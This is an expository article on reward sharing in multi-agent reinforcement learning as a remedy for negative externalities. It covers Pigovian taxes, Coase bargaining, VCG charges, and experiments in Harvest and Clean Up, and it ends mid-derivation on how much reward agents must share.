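# Reward sharing between agents as a remedy for negative externalities in multi-agent reinforcement learning

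## How one agent's actions lower another agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in one environment, and each usually learns from its own reward alone. An agent may then lower the others' rewards without being penalised in training. Economists call such harm a negative externality and have long studied it in pollution, overfishing and traffic. Reward sharing is a family of proposed remedies in which agents receive part of one another's reward, or give one another reward for good behaviour, so that an agent that harms others gets less reward itself.

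### Agents that learn side by side

At each step the environment is in a state, for instance the positions of all players and all apples on a map. The agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

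$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a default discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting therefore reduces the weight an agent gives to future damage, even when the damage will fall on the agent itself.

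A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such games by their rewards. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, so each already takes effects on the group into account. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. Most of the harm from externalities occurs in mixed-motive games.

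The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to let each learn independently. Q-learning, a common algorithm, shows what that leaves out. Agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after every step it moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\,\big]$$

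Here $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment, $s'$ is the new state and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward. The formula includes no other agent's reward, so if agent $i$ destroys something that agent $j$ needed, the loss affects agent $i$'s estimate only if it changes the rewards agent $i$ later receives. Each agent also treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they learn. Du and colleagues give this as a reason why independent learning performs worse in groups.

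### A definition, and a game to try it on

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, a proposal for taxing learning agents, carry the economists' definition over to this setting: there is an externality whenever an agent's action affects others in a way that its own reward does not reflect. To put a number on it, write $R_j(s,a_i)$ for agent $j$'s expected return when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ and everyone otherwise follows their policies. The externality of $a_i$ on agent $j$, relative to a baseline action $b_i$, is

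$$X_{ij} = R_j(s,a_i) - R_j(s,b_i)$$

A value below zero is a negative externality, provided that agent $i$'s own reward leaves the loss out.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which this is a problem. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds the game from two rules. A player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. These rules produce the following payoffs, with player A's reward first:

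| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns 1 more by defecting whether B cooperates or defects, which makes defection A's dominant action. By symmetry, it is also B's. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing action alone. It also gives the pair the lowest welfare, defined as the unweighted sum of their rewards. Welfare is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does.

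The externality explains the gap. A player who defects instead of cooperating gains 1 and lowers the other player's reward by 3. Each defection therefore lowers welfare by 2, but the defector's own reward includes only the gain.

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent can gain by defecting, although all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Willis and colleagues add the condition that each act of cooperation raises welfare. They also separate strict dilemmas, in which defecting always earns an agent more, from partial ones, in which it does so only against some choices by the others. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) distinguish two motives for defecting, which are fear of being left cooperating among defectors and greed, the temptation to defect among cooperators. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains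 both, since defecting earns 1 instead of 0 against a defector and 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator.

### The choice of baseline

The figure of 3 is measured against a baseline of cooperation. If the baseline is defection instead, defecting harms nobody and cooperating confers a benefit of 3, even though the game is the same. The table applies several baselines to one event, in which A defects while B cooperates.

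| A's defection compared with | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| A cooperating | B loses 3 |
| A defecting | B loses nothing |
| A's usual behaviour, if A defects half the time | B loses 1.5 |
| The joint action with the highest welfare | A and B together lose 2 |

The comparison with usual behaviour is adapted from cooperative learning. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the formula, which holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what the agent's own policy might have done. This works well for identifying which team member deserves credit, but as a measure of harm it makes an agent that always defects appear harmless, because the agent's behaviour exactly matches its own average.

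Hua and colleagues make the comparison with the best joint action, subtracting the welfare that results from one agent's actual action from the welfare the best joint action would bring. Their figure is 2 rather than 3 because it subtracts A's gain from B's loss. It measures the welfare the group forgoes rather than B's loss alone.

Another answer comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for collective choice. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) measures an agent's social harm as the difference between the most the others could receive if that agent's preferences were ignored and what they receive when those preferences count. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a welfare-maximising rule selects mutual cooperation, and B receives 3. If A's preferences were ignored, B could receive 4. A's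 social harm is therefore 1, even though A cooperated, because the baseline is the outcome that is best for B.

Comparing each action with doing nothing does not always solve the problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which concerns agents that should avoid damaging side effects, shows that the baseline must be chosen carefully. Comparing the present state with the starting state penalises the agent for changes it did not make. Comparing it with the state that would exist had the agent never acted avoids that error but can penalise one action many times. The paper therefore compares each step with inaction at that step alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no inaction to compare with, because a player must choose one of two actions and neither is more passive than the other.

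Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, accept that somebody has to pick the default: a placebo when judging a drug, standard clinical practice when judging negligence. They also point out that comparing expected outcomes can miss harm. Suppose half of untreated patients die of a disease. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest; another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, so their expected outcomes are equal, but with the second, one patient in ten dies who would have lived untreated. Measuring an externality in expected returns misses the same kind of harm. This matters less for agents that maximise expected return, because they ignore the distinction in their own returns too.

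The baseline doesn't affect a comparison between two of agent $i$'s actions, because the baseline term is the same for both and cancels. B's reward is therefore 3 lower when A defects than when A cooperates, whichever baseline is used. The baseline does determine whether A owes B for defecting or B owes A for cooperating, which becomes important once agents start to pay one another.

### Harvest and Clean Up

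Most experiments on reward sharing use richer worlds than a two-by-two table. Two of them recur so often that their rules are worth knowing.

In Harvest, agents walk around a map and eat apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples regrow faster where other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 0.005 per step if one apple lies within two squares, 0.02 if two do, and 0.05 if three or more do. The probability is zero if none do, so a patch with no apples left stays empty until the 1,000-step episode ends.

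Independent learners pick too many apples because each bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose that eating an apple now prevents $c$ future apples from growing, and that $n$ agents would have shared those apples equally. Ignoring discounting, the eater gains 1 apple and loses $c/n$. It therefore benefits whenever $c$ is less than $n$, although the group loses whenever $c$ exceeds 1. A lone agent bears the whole loss, so it has reason to be careful. With seven agents, the eater still benefits if eating one apple prevents six others from growing.

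The experiments fit this account. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but in groups, learning at first reduced the harvest. After about 900 episodes, the agents had become so efficient at reaching apples that they stripped the map by around the middle of each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, added agents one at a time and found that groups of two to four sustained their apple supply, but it collapsed in groups of five to seven.

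Perolat's agents later recovered by learning to tag one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. This left fewer agents on the map at any time, which let the apples regrow. The externality of not tagging also changed during training. After 500 episodes, one more agent abstaining from the beam lowered everyone's returns. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were already abstaining, one more abstainer raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other abstainers. The same behaviour can harm or help others depending on what they have learned to do, so a measured externality applies only to a particular set of policies.

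In Clean Up, apples are again worth 1, but they grow only if a river some distance from the orchard is clean enough. In Hughes and colleagues' version, waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step. Apple growth falls as waste builds up and stops when waste covers 40 per cent of the river. Each episode begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow. An agent earns no reward for cleaning and cannot pick apples while at the river, so the apples its work makes possible go to the agents in the orchard.

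Recordings made by Willis and colleagues in 2025 show agents following this incentive. Three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and came back to clean only when apples had stopped growing.

To measure how much reward is at stake, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these worlds, first on individual rewards and then on the group's total reward. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

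| Mean return | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |

The return of zero in Clean Up probably has two causes: agents have an incentive to leave the work to others, and they may never discover that cleaning makes apples grow. In Guo's version, apples grow only when at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no result. Willis and colleagues first taught their agents to clean in a simplified single-player version, and those agents kept cleaning at least some of the time. The zero therefore overstates how much selfishness alone lowers the return.

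Researchers check whether such environments are dilemmas by drawing a Schelling diagram, which shows how much an agent would earn by cooperating or defecting, depending on how many others cooperate. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues found greed, meaning that an agent does better by not cleaning once enough others clean. In Harvest they found fear, where cooperating earns more reward as long as everyone else cooperates. Willis and colleagues found that defecting always earned more in their version of Harvest. The two teams used different maps and took their "cooperative" policies from agents trained in different ways, and either difference may explain the disagreement. Nobody can write down the cooperative action in a game of a thousand steps, so researchers use trained agents to represent cooperation, and the shape of the dilemma depends partly on which agents they use.

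### Hard cases

In a constant-sum game, such as chess, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Any move that raises one player's expected reward lowers the combined expected reward of the others by the same amount, so it meets the definition of a negative externality. But reward sharing cannot raise welfare, because the total is fixed. An agent that weighed everyone's reward equally with its own would have no reason to prefer one move to another. With three or more players, two can still help each other, but only by lowering the combined reward of the rest.

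An action that harms another agent can also raise total welfare, if the actor gains more than the other agent loses. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gained 5 instead of 1, defecting would still lower the other player's reward by 3, but each defection would raise welfare by 2. Both players would then prefer mutual defection, at 5 each, to mutual cooperation, at 3 each. With the harm fixed at 3, the game is a dilemma only when the defector's gain $g$ is between 0 and 3.

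Harvest is a less artificial example of the same problem. Every apple an agent eats is one that nobody else can eat, so an agent can avoid all harm to others only by eating nothing. When Guo and colleagues trained agents to favour the others' reward over their own, in extreme cases the agents stopped collecting apples altogether. A good remedy has to make agents weigh the harm they do, but still let them do it when the benefit is greater.

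An environment can have many externalities without being a social dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, a test environment for five agents, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all the agents, and a blue one gives 3 split among all except the eater. Eating a mushroom causes more of its colour to grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth, even though the immediate rewards seem to set its interests against the group's. Willis and colleagues concluded that the environment did not meet their definition of a dilemma, because welfare was highest when one agent defected. Agents placed directly in the full group nevertheless ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little reward, because the reward from others eating green ones came too late for the algorithm to connect it to its cause. Poor results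 from independent learners can therefore be due to poor learning as well as bad incentives.

Withheld benefits are the hardest case. An agent that spends the episode in the orchard and never visits the river does nothing to dirty it, but may still harm the others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a neighbour who promised to water the plants and did not. In their account, a failure to act can be a cause, and it harms someone if it leaves that person below a default level of well-being. They accept that people will disagree about the default and consider this a merit of the definition, because it shows what the dispute is about. The agent in the orchard harms the others if the default is that agents take turns cleaning the river, but merely fails to help them if no agent is obliged to clean.

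The dispute doesn't affect what an agent should do if it counts gains and losses to others equally, because the baseline cancels and cleaning helps the others by the same amount either way. It matters a great deal if the agent counts only losses. The side-effect penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* counts only changes for the worse relative to inaction, and inaction itself incurs no penalty. An agent with such a penalty might hold back in Harvest, where the harm lies in picking too much, but it would have no reason from the penalty to go to the river in Clean Up.

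## What it means to internalise an externality

Internalising an externality means changing an agent's reward so that it includes the effects of the agent's actions on others. Economists have proposed two ways of doing this. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed that the state should charge people for the harm they cause. In 1960 Ronald Coase replied that the people concerned could sometimes resolve the problem by bargaining. Reward sharing borrows from both approaches.

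Agent A can take an action that gives it a reward of 4 and agent B a reward of −10. If A abstains, both get 0. The action lowers their total reward by 6, but A considers only its own reward, so it acts anyway.

### Pigou's tax

Pigou's remedy is to tax A by the amount of the harm. With a tax of 10, acting brings A 4 − 10 = −6, so A abstains and pays nothing. Any tax above 4 would also stop the act, but with a tax of 10 the authority needn't know what the act is worth to A. If it were worth 12, A would act, pay the 10 and keep 2, and welfare would rise by 2. A tax of 13 would prevent that gain. According to *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021), Pigou also proposed that the state subsidise external benefits, and held that each industry has one best rate of tax or subsidy.

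According to Ng and colleagues, Pigou's approach requires a central authority to know B's loss fairly accurately and to be able to collect the tax.

The tax prevents the harm without compensating anyone. The economist William Baumol showed in 1972 that paying victims compensation tied to the size of their loss is inefficient, although paying them a fixed lump sum is not. If B could avoid the damage by moving away at a cost of 1, it would have no reason to move if it were sure of receiving 10 in compensation.

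### Coase's bargain

Coase objected that people who propose a tax take for granted who is harming whom. A loses 4 if it is stopped, so the problem is "of a reciprocal nature", and somebody has to decide whether to let A harm B or B harm A. His main example was cattle that eat a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, she limits her herd to the size at which one more steer would destroy as much as it earns. If she isn't liable, the farmer will pay her to reduce the herd to that same size.

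The same thing happens with A and B. Suppose A has the right to act. B can offer it 6 to abstain, which leaves A with 6 instead of 4 and B with −6 instead of −10. Any payment between 4 and 10 would leave both better off. Now suppose B has the right to be left alone. A would have to buy permission, but it can offer at most 4 and B would want at least 10, so A abstains again and both get 0. Deciding who holds the right means choosing the baseline for measuring harm, and it determines who pays but not what A does.

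Economists call the general result the Coase theorem: if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights. Deryugina and colleagues give a short proof. Let A choose an amount $h$ of some activity, and let $\phi_A(h)$ and $\phi_B(h)$ be the two agents' rewards. Suppose B holds the right and offers to permit $h$ in return for a payment $T$. B wants the largest possible $\phi_B(h) + T$, but A will accept only if it does at least as well as with no activity:

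$$\phi_A(h) - T \ge \phi_A(0)$$

B therefore charges the most A will accept, $T = \phi_A(h) - \phi_A(0)$, and is left choosing $h$ to maximise

$$\phi_A(h) + \phi_B(h) - \phi_A(0)$$

The last term is constant, so B's selfish choice also maximises welfare. If A holds the right instead, the constant becomes A's reward from doing as it likes, and the best $h$ stays the same.

### What the theorem assumes

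Each premise of the theorem matters in the example:

- **Defined rights.** If A and B disagree about whether A may act, they have no agreed starting point for a price. Deryugina and colleagues found that such disagreement is a major reason why American pollution disputes end in court.
- **Enforceable agreements.** If B pays the 6 first and A acts anyway, A ends with 10 and B with −16.
- **Low bargaining costs.** The deal is worth 6 to the two of them together, so they won't make it if negotiating costs more than that.
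- **Known preferences.** If B thinks the act is worth only 2 to A, it may offer 3, and A will refuse.
- **A transferable good that both value alike.** If each unit B hands over is worth only a third of a unit to A, B must pay more than 12 to make up for A's 4, and that is more than the 10 it would save.

Economists have stated the last premise precisely. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) cites Leonid Hurwicz's proof that the final allocation is independent of who holds the rights only if preferences are quasi-linear. That is, each party's utility is the value it gets from the activity plus the money it holds, so being richer doesn't change how much the activity is worth to it.

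This premise is awkward for learning agents because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying all of A's rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best for A. But the act now brings A 40 against B's loss of 10, so a tax of 10 no longer stops it, and B would lose more by compensating A for not acting than it loses from the act. Anyone who adds up or transfers rewards has to assume that one agent's unit is worth the same as another's.

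When the premises hold, people bargain much as Coase expected. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave laboratory subjects a choice between sets of payments. One person was entitled to choose, and the others could offer that person money. The experimenters enforced any agreement. When everyone knew the payments and one person held the right, 89.5 per cent of 114 decisions were efficient. Efficient decisions were much less common when subjects knew less or two people held the right jointly.

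The greater difficulty is the number of agents. Suppose ten agents each lose 1 from A's act. Together they would pay A more than 4 to stop, but each would rather let the other nine pay. Deryugina and colleagues report a proof that, for this reason, the theorem generally holds only for two parties, although bargains in larger groups can still improve welfare. They also cite a study of companies drilling into shared oil fields. Four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups could agree on nothing. Harvest and Clean Up experiments often have five or more agents, so bargaining there can't rely on the two-party theorem.

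### Asking the agents what the harm is worth

Both remedies depend on information about preferences, which agents may have reason to misreport. Mechanism design offers a way to obtain this information. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, every agent reports how much it values each possible outcome. The operator chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent for its social harm, which is the value the others lost because that agent's preferences were counted.

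In the example, A reports that acting is worth 4, and B reports that being left alone is worth 10, so the operator forbids the act. A pays nothing, and B pays 4 because A would have acted and gained 4 if B's preferences had not counted. If the act were worth 12 to A, the operator would allow it and A would pay 10, as under Pigou's tax. The agent whose preferred outcome is chosen pays what the other loses, which matches Coase's point that preventing harm to one party harms the other.

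Lying doesn't help either agent. B's charge depends only on A's report, so B can't reduce it by reporting a different number. Exaggerating would change the outcome only if A valued the act at more than 10, and B would then pay more than the quiet is worth to it. Unlike Coase's bargain, the scheme doesn't pay A for abstaining, because B's payment of 4 goes to the operator.

Ng and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly in a changing environment. At each step, every agent submits a value for each joint action, including the rewards and charges it expects later. The mechanism then picks the joint action and collects the charges. They prove that an agent does best by reporting honestly if the others do, but the proof assumes that agents know exactly how the environment works.

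They also show how the scheme can fail when agents reason differently about the charges. Two agents want to reach a treasure through a tunnel that only one of them can enter. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent enters, pays a charge of 90 and gains 10. But if the first agent subtracts the expected charge in advance and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the second agent gets the treasure even though it values it less.

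Ng and colleagues argue that such charges could restrain an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips, since at some point the other agents' combined losses would outweigh its gains. They accept that this works only if the agents have roughly equal power. If one agent's welfare dominates the total, the mechanism will keep producing outcomes that favour that agent.

### Sharing reward and giving it away

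Under reward exchange, neither agent has to bargain or report anything. Each keeps a proportion $s$ of its own reward and receives the remaining $1-s$ of the other's. If A acts, it gets $4s - 10(1-s)$, and if it abstains it gets 0. It therefore abstains when

$$4s < 10(1-s), \quad \text{that is, when } s < \tfrac{5}{7}$$

At $s = 0.5$, A would receive 2 − 5 = −3 for acting. At $s = 0.8$, it would receive 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, so it would still act, although B would receive −7.2 rather than −10.

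Sharing more than necessary can also reduce welfare. If the act were worth 12 to A, it would raise welfare, but A would abstain whenever $s$ was below 5/11. In this two-agent case, only $s = 0.5$ leads A to the right choice for every combination of gain and loss, because A then weighs both equally.

An unconditional gift does not change A's incentive to act in a single encounter. If B gives A 6 whatever A does, A gets 10 by acting and 6 by abstaining, so the difference is still 4. A gift can affect A's behaviour only if A learns to connect the gift with its own actions, which takes repeated encounters.

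| Remedy | A's choice | A's final reward | B's final reward | Who must know what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acts | 4 | −10 | Nobody needs to know anything |
| Tax of 10 | Abstains | 0 | 0 | The authority must know B's loss and see what A does |
| B pays A 6 for abstaining | Abstains | 6 | −6 | B must know roughly what A will accept, and someone must verify that A abstained |
| Charges based on reports | Abstains | 0 | −4 | The operator needs honest reports from both |
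| Reward exchange, $s = 0.5$ | Abstains | 0 | 0 | Someone must measure and transfer both rewards |
| Unconditional gift of 6 | Acts | 10 | −16 | Nobody needs to know anything |

The tax and reward exchange both leave A worse off, since it would have had 4 if left alone. Of the remedies that stop the act, only B's payment makes A better off, so it is the only one A would accept voluntarily if they met only once. Exchange becomes attractive when each agent sometimes harms the other. If each is equally likely to be in A's position, each expects an average of −3 per encounter without exchange and 0 with it.

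### Moving reward and adding concern for others

Researchers can also make an agent count harm to others without transferring anything, by changing the signal it trains on. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train agent A on a weighted average of the two agents' rewards:

$$U_A = (1-w)\,r_A + w\,r_B$$

An agent with $w = 0$ is selfish, and one with $w = 0.5$ weights both rewards equally. If $w = 1-s$, A receives the same signal as it would under reward exchange, so with two agents and fixed weights, the two methods give A the same incentives. A abstains when $w$ is above 2/7.

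Exchange moves reward between agents and conserves the total, while prosociality changes only the signal an agent trains on. At $s = 0.5$, exchange turns the act's rewards of 4 for A and −10 for B into −3 each, which still add up to −6. If A alone is prosocial, with $w = 0.5$, A trains on −3 and B trains on −10. These signals add up to −13, but A has still collected 4 and B has still lost 10.

The difference between a binding exchange and prosocial preferences matters if each agent works for an owner who collects its reward. Under a binding exchange, the agent maximises what its owner actually receives, but a prosocial agent does not. When a prosocial agent A abstains, its owner gives up 4 and B's owner avoids a loss of 10, but B's owner transfers nothing to A's owner. A's owner could recover the 4 by removing A's concern for B. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with $w = 0.5$ always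 cooperates, because cooperating raises the joint total. A selfish partner defects against it, so its owner gets 0, whereas a selfish agent would have earned its owner 1.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found an exception in the Stag Hunt. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. Suppose each player receives 2 if both hunt, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone. A selfish agent will hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to do so. For an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally, the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. It hunts more readily, its partner learns that hunting earns more, and both end up with 2. A self-interested owner has reason to make its agent prosocial, because the partner's best response is to cooperate too.

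In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments with two agents, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The effect was less reliable in groups of five. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could greatly improve the outcome, but when all five agents interacted with one another, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that more concern for others can backfire in games that lack the Stag Hunt's structure. They advise keeping $w$ at or below 0.5, so that an agent sacrifices its own reward only when the total rises.

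Inequity aversion, the method of Hughes and colleagues, departs further from sharing. Each agent trains on its own reward minus two penalties, one for having less than others and one for having more. With two agents, the signal is

$$U_A = r_A - \alpha\max(r_B - r_A,\,0) - \beta\max(r_A - r_B,\,0)$$

When A is ahead, this reduces to $(1-\beta)r_A + \beta r_B$, the same signal as prosocial training with $w = \beta$. When A is behind, it becomes $(1+\alpha)r_A - \alpha r_B$, which gives A a reason to lower B's reward. The penalties only subtract, so the total reward isn't conserved. Rewards arrive at different times in a game with many steps, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

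Both penalties can support cooperation, but in different ways. In Clean Up, agents that disliked being ahead cooperated more, while a dislike of being behind didn't help. In Harvest, a dislike of being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. A dislike of being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five had it, because that agent used a beam to fine those who took too much. Envy therefore worked through enforcement, so it depended on the game giving agents a way to punish.

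Owners may also differ in how much concern they want their agents to have. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different preferences about how reward should be distributed within the group. In two mixed-motive games, agents trained in these mixed populations learned policies that performed better and generalised more widely than those learned in populations with identical preferences. This result supports varying the degree of concern, but owners are still tempted to set it to zero.

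### Learning a Pigovian tax

Pigou's authority needs to know the harm in advance. In LOPT, short for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, Hua and colleagues replace it with a learning agent called the tax planner. At every step the planner observes the whole environment and everyone's actions and rewards. It then sets a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance rate $\delta_i$ for each agent, whose reward becomes

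$$r_i - \theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j$$

The planner in LOPT takes a proportion of each agent's reward as a tax and divides the proceeds among the agents as allowances. Its reward is the group's total, and a penalty in its training pushes taxes and allowances towards balance. LOPT is in effect a form of reward sharing in which a central planner can change the proportions at every step.

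Hua and colleagues first tested LOPT in Escape Room. One agent can open a door and collect 10, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Selfish agents either stay put or wait at the door for someone else to pull. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of which must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of which must pull it. By taxing the agent at the door and rewarding the agents at the lever, LOPT reached the best total in both versions and finished episodes in a single step, while independent learners failed completely.

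In Clean Up with two agents, LOPT came close to the best possible welfare on both a 7-by-7 and a 10-by-10 map. With five agents on an 18-by-25 map, it outperformed three other learning methods. In one recorded episode, one agent cleaned full-time, two split their time between the river and the orchard, and two only picked apples. LOPT taxed the pickers heavily and gave the full-time cleaner large allowances.

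These results show that a well-informed planner can steer agents towards high welfare, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by charging the true externality. Hua and colleagues measure the externality as total welfare lost, which in the 4-against-10 example is 6 rather than 10. (Their formula adds this amount to the agent's reward, but their proof subtracts it, as a tax must.) A charge of 6 does stop A, since 4 − 6 is negative. But if the act were worth 6 to A, the charge would be only 4, and A would go ahead and lower welfare by 4. In a single encounter, subtracting the lost welfare gives A the same incentives as keeping two-thirds of its own reward and taking one-third of B's, so A still counts its own gain twice as heavily as B's loss.

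The planner trains directly on total reward, so it can settle on whatever rates work, even if they don't fit that definition. The proof that it will arrive at the intended tax leaves out the agents' influence on one another, which is the main difficulty in games like Clean Up. The planner also observes everything that happens and can impose any rate, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder among agents with separate owners.

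### Bargaining while still learning

Coase's theorem assumes that both parties know what they want. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) ask whether the theorem still holds when the parties have to find this out by trial and error. Two players repeatedly choose from the same list of actions. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own choice, while the downstream player's depends on both players' choices, as when a factory pollutes a river that another firm uses. Rewards are noisy, and neither player knows the average rewards.

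The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always making the best choice. A player learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. Scheid and colleagues apply the same measure to the two players' combined reward.

Without property rights, the players can't pay each other, and the better the upstream player learns, the more consistently it picks the action that is best for itself. If that isn't the best action for the pair, their combined regret grows in proportion to $T$. In the 4-against-10 example, A learns to act every time, and the pair loses about 6 per round.

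In this model, property rights allow one player to offer a payment for a particular action. If the upstream player has the right to choose, the downstream player can pay it to choose differently. The smallest payment that works is the reward the upstream player gives up, which is 4 in the example, but the downstream player doesn't know that figure. Scheid and colleagues' algorithm, BELGIC, finds it by binary search. It repeats each offer for many rounds because the upstream player is still learning and needs time to respond. It then lowers the offer if the upstream player mostly accepted, or raises it if the upstream player mostly refused. After doing this for every action, the downstream player uses a standard learning algorithm to find which action is most worth paying for.

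With this method, combined regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ when the upstream player uses the common UCB algorithm. The average loss per round therefore falls towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. In a simulation with ten actions and five million rounds, the best output was 5 for the upstream firm alone and 8 for the pair, and payments moved the firm's output towards 8. The externality was positive, so the downstream firm was paying for more production. The same argument works if the downstream player holds the right and the upstream player has to buy permission.

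Coase's conclusion therefore does not require the parties to know their preferences from the start. It still requires the other premises, which the model builds in: there are only two players, payments follow automatically from actions, and the downstream player can see the upstream player's choice. The downstream player also keeps almost the whole benefit. A would end up with little more than the 4 it could get anyway, while B would lose about 4 instead of 10.

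The proof also requires the upstream player to respond to each offer by learning which action pays best at that price. A player that understood the search could do better by refusing low offers. If A turned down every offer below 9, B would conclude that A's price was 9 and keep paying it.

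## How much reward agents must share

Bargaining over single actions takes many offers, and a player can profit by refusing low offers, whereas reward exchange needs only one agreement. Before play begins, every agent commits to keeping the same proportion $s$ of its future reward and dividing the rest equally among the others. The agents have to settle how large $s$ can be before they again ignore the harm they do.

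### One proportion for everyone

With $n$ agents whose own rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, agent $i$ ends up with

$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Each agent gives away $1-s$ of its reward in $n-1$ equal parts. At $s=1$ nothing changes hands. At $s=1/n$, each part is

$$\frac{1-\frac1n}{n-1} = \frac1n$$

so agent $i$ receives $1/n$ of every agent's reward, its own included. That is the team's average reward. An agent can then do better only by raising the group's total, and its interests match the group's exactly.

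Agents can often stop well short of that. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and keeps $s$ of it. By cooperating, it would have given the other player 3 and received $1-s$ of that back. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$3(1-s) > s, \quad \text{that is, when } s < \tfrac34$$

At $s=0.7$, for instance, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
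| **A defects** | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 0.2 more by cooperating, whatever B does. At exactly 3/4 it would be indifferent.

Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest proportion of their own reward that agents can keep while sharing still resolves the dilemma. They count a dilemma as resolved only when cooperation is every agent's dominant action. A high level means that agents need to share only a little of their reward. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change the level. In the last round, agents have no later rounds to consider, so they play as they would in a single game, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

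The level is 2/3 in two other games of the same kind, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1, and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so the condition is $2(1-s) > s$.

### Larger groups

Now let $n$ agents all affect one another. A defector gains $d$, and a cooperator provides a benefit $c$ that the other $n-1$ agents divide equally. Agent $i$ holds a proportion $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of each other agent's reward, so it gets that proportion of $c$ back when it cooperates. It cooperates when

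$$\frac{1-s}{n-1}\,c > s\,d, \quad \text{that is, when } s < \frac{c}{c+d(n-1)}$$

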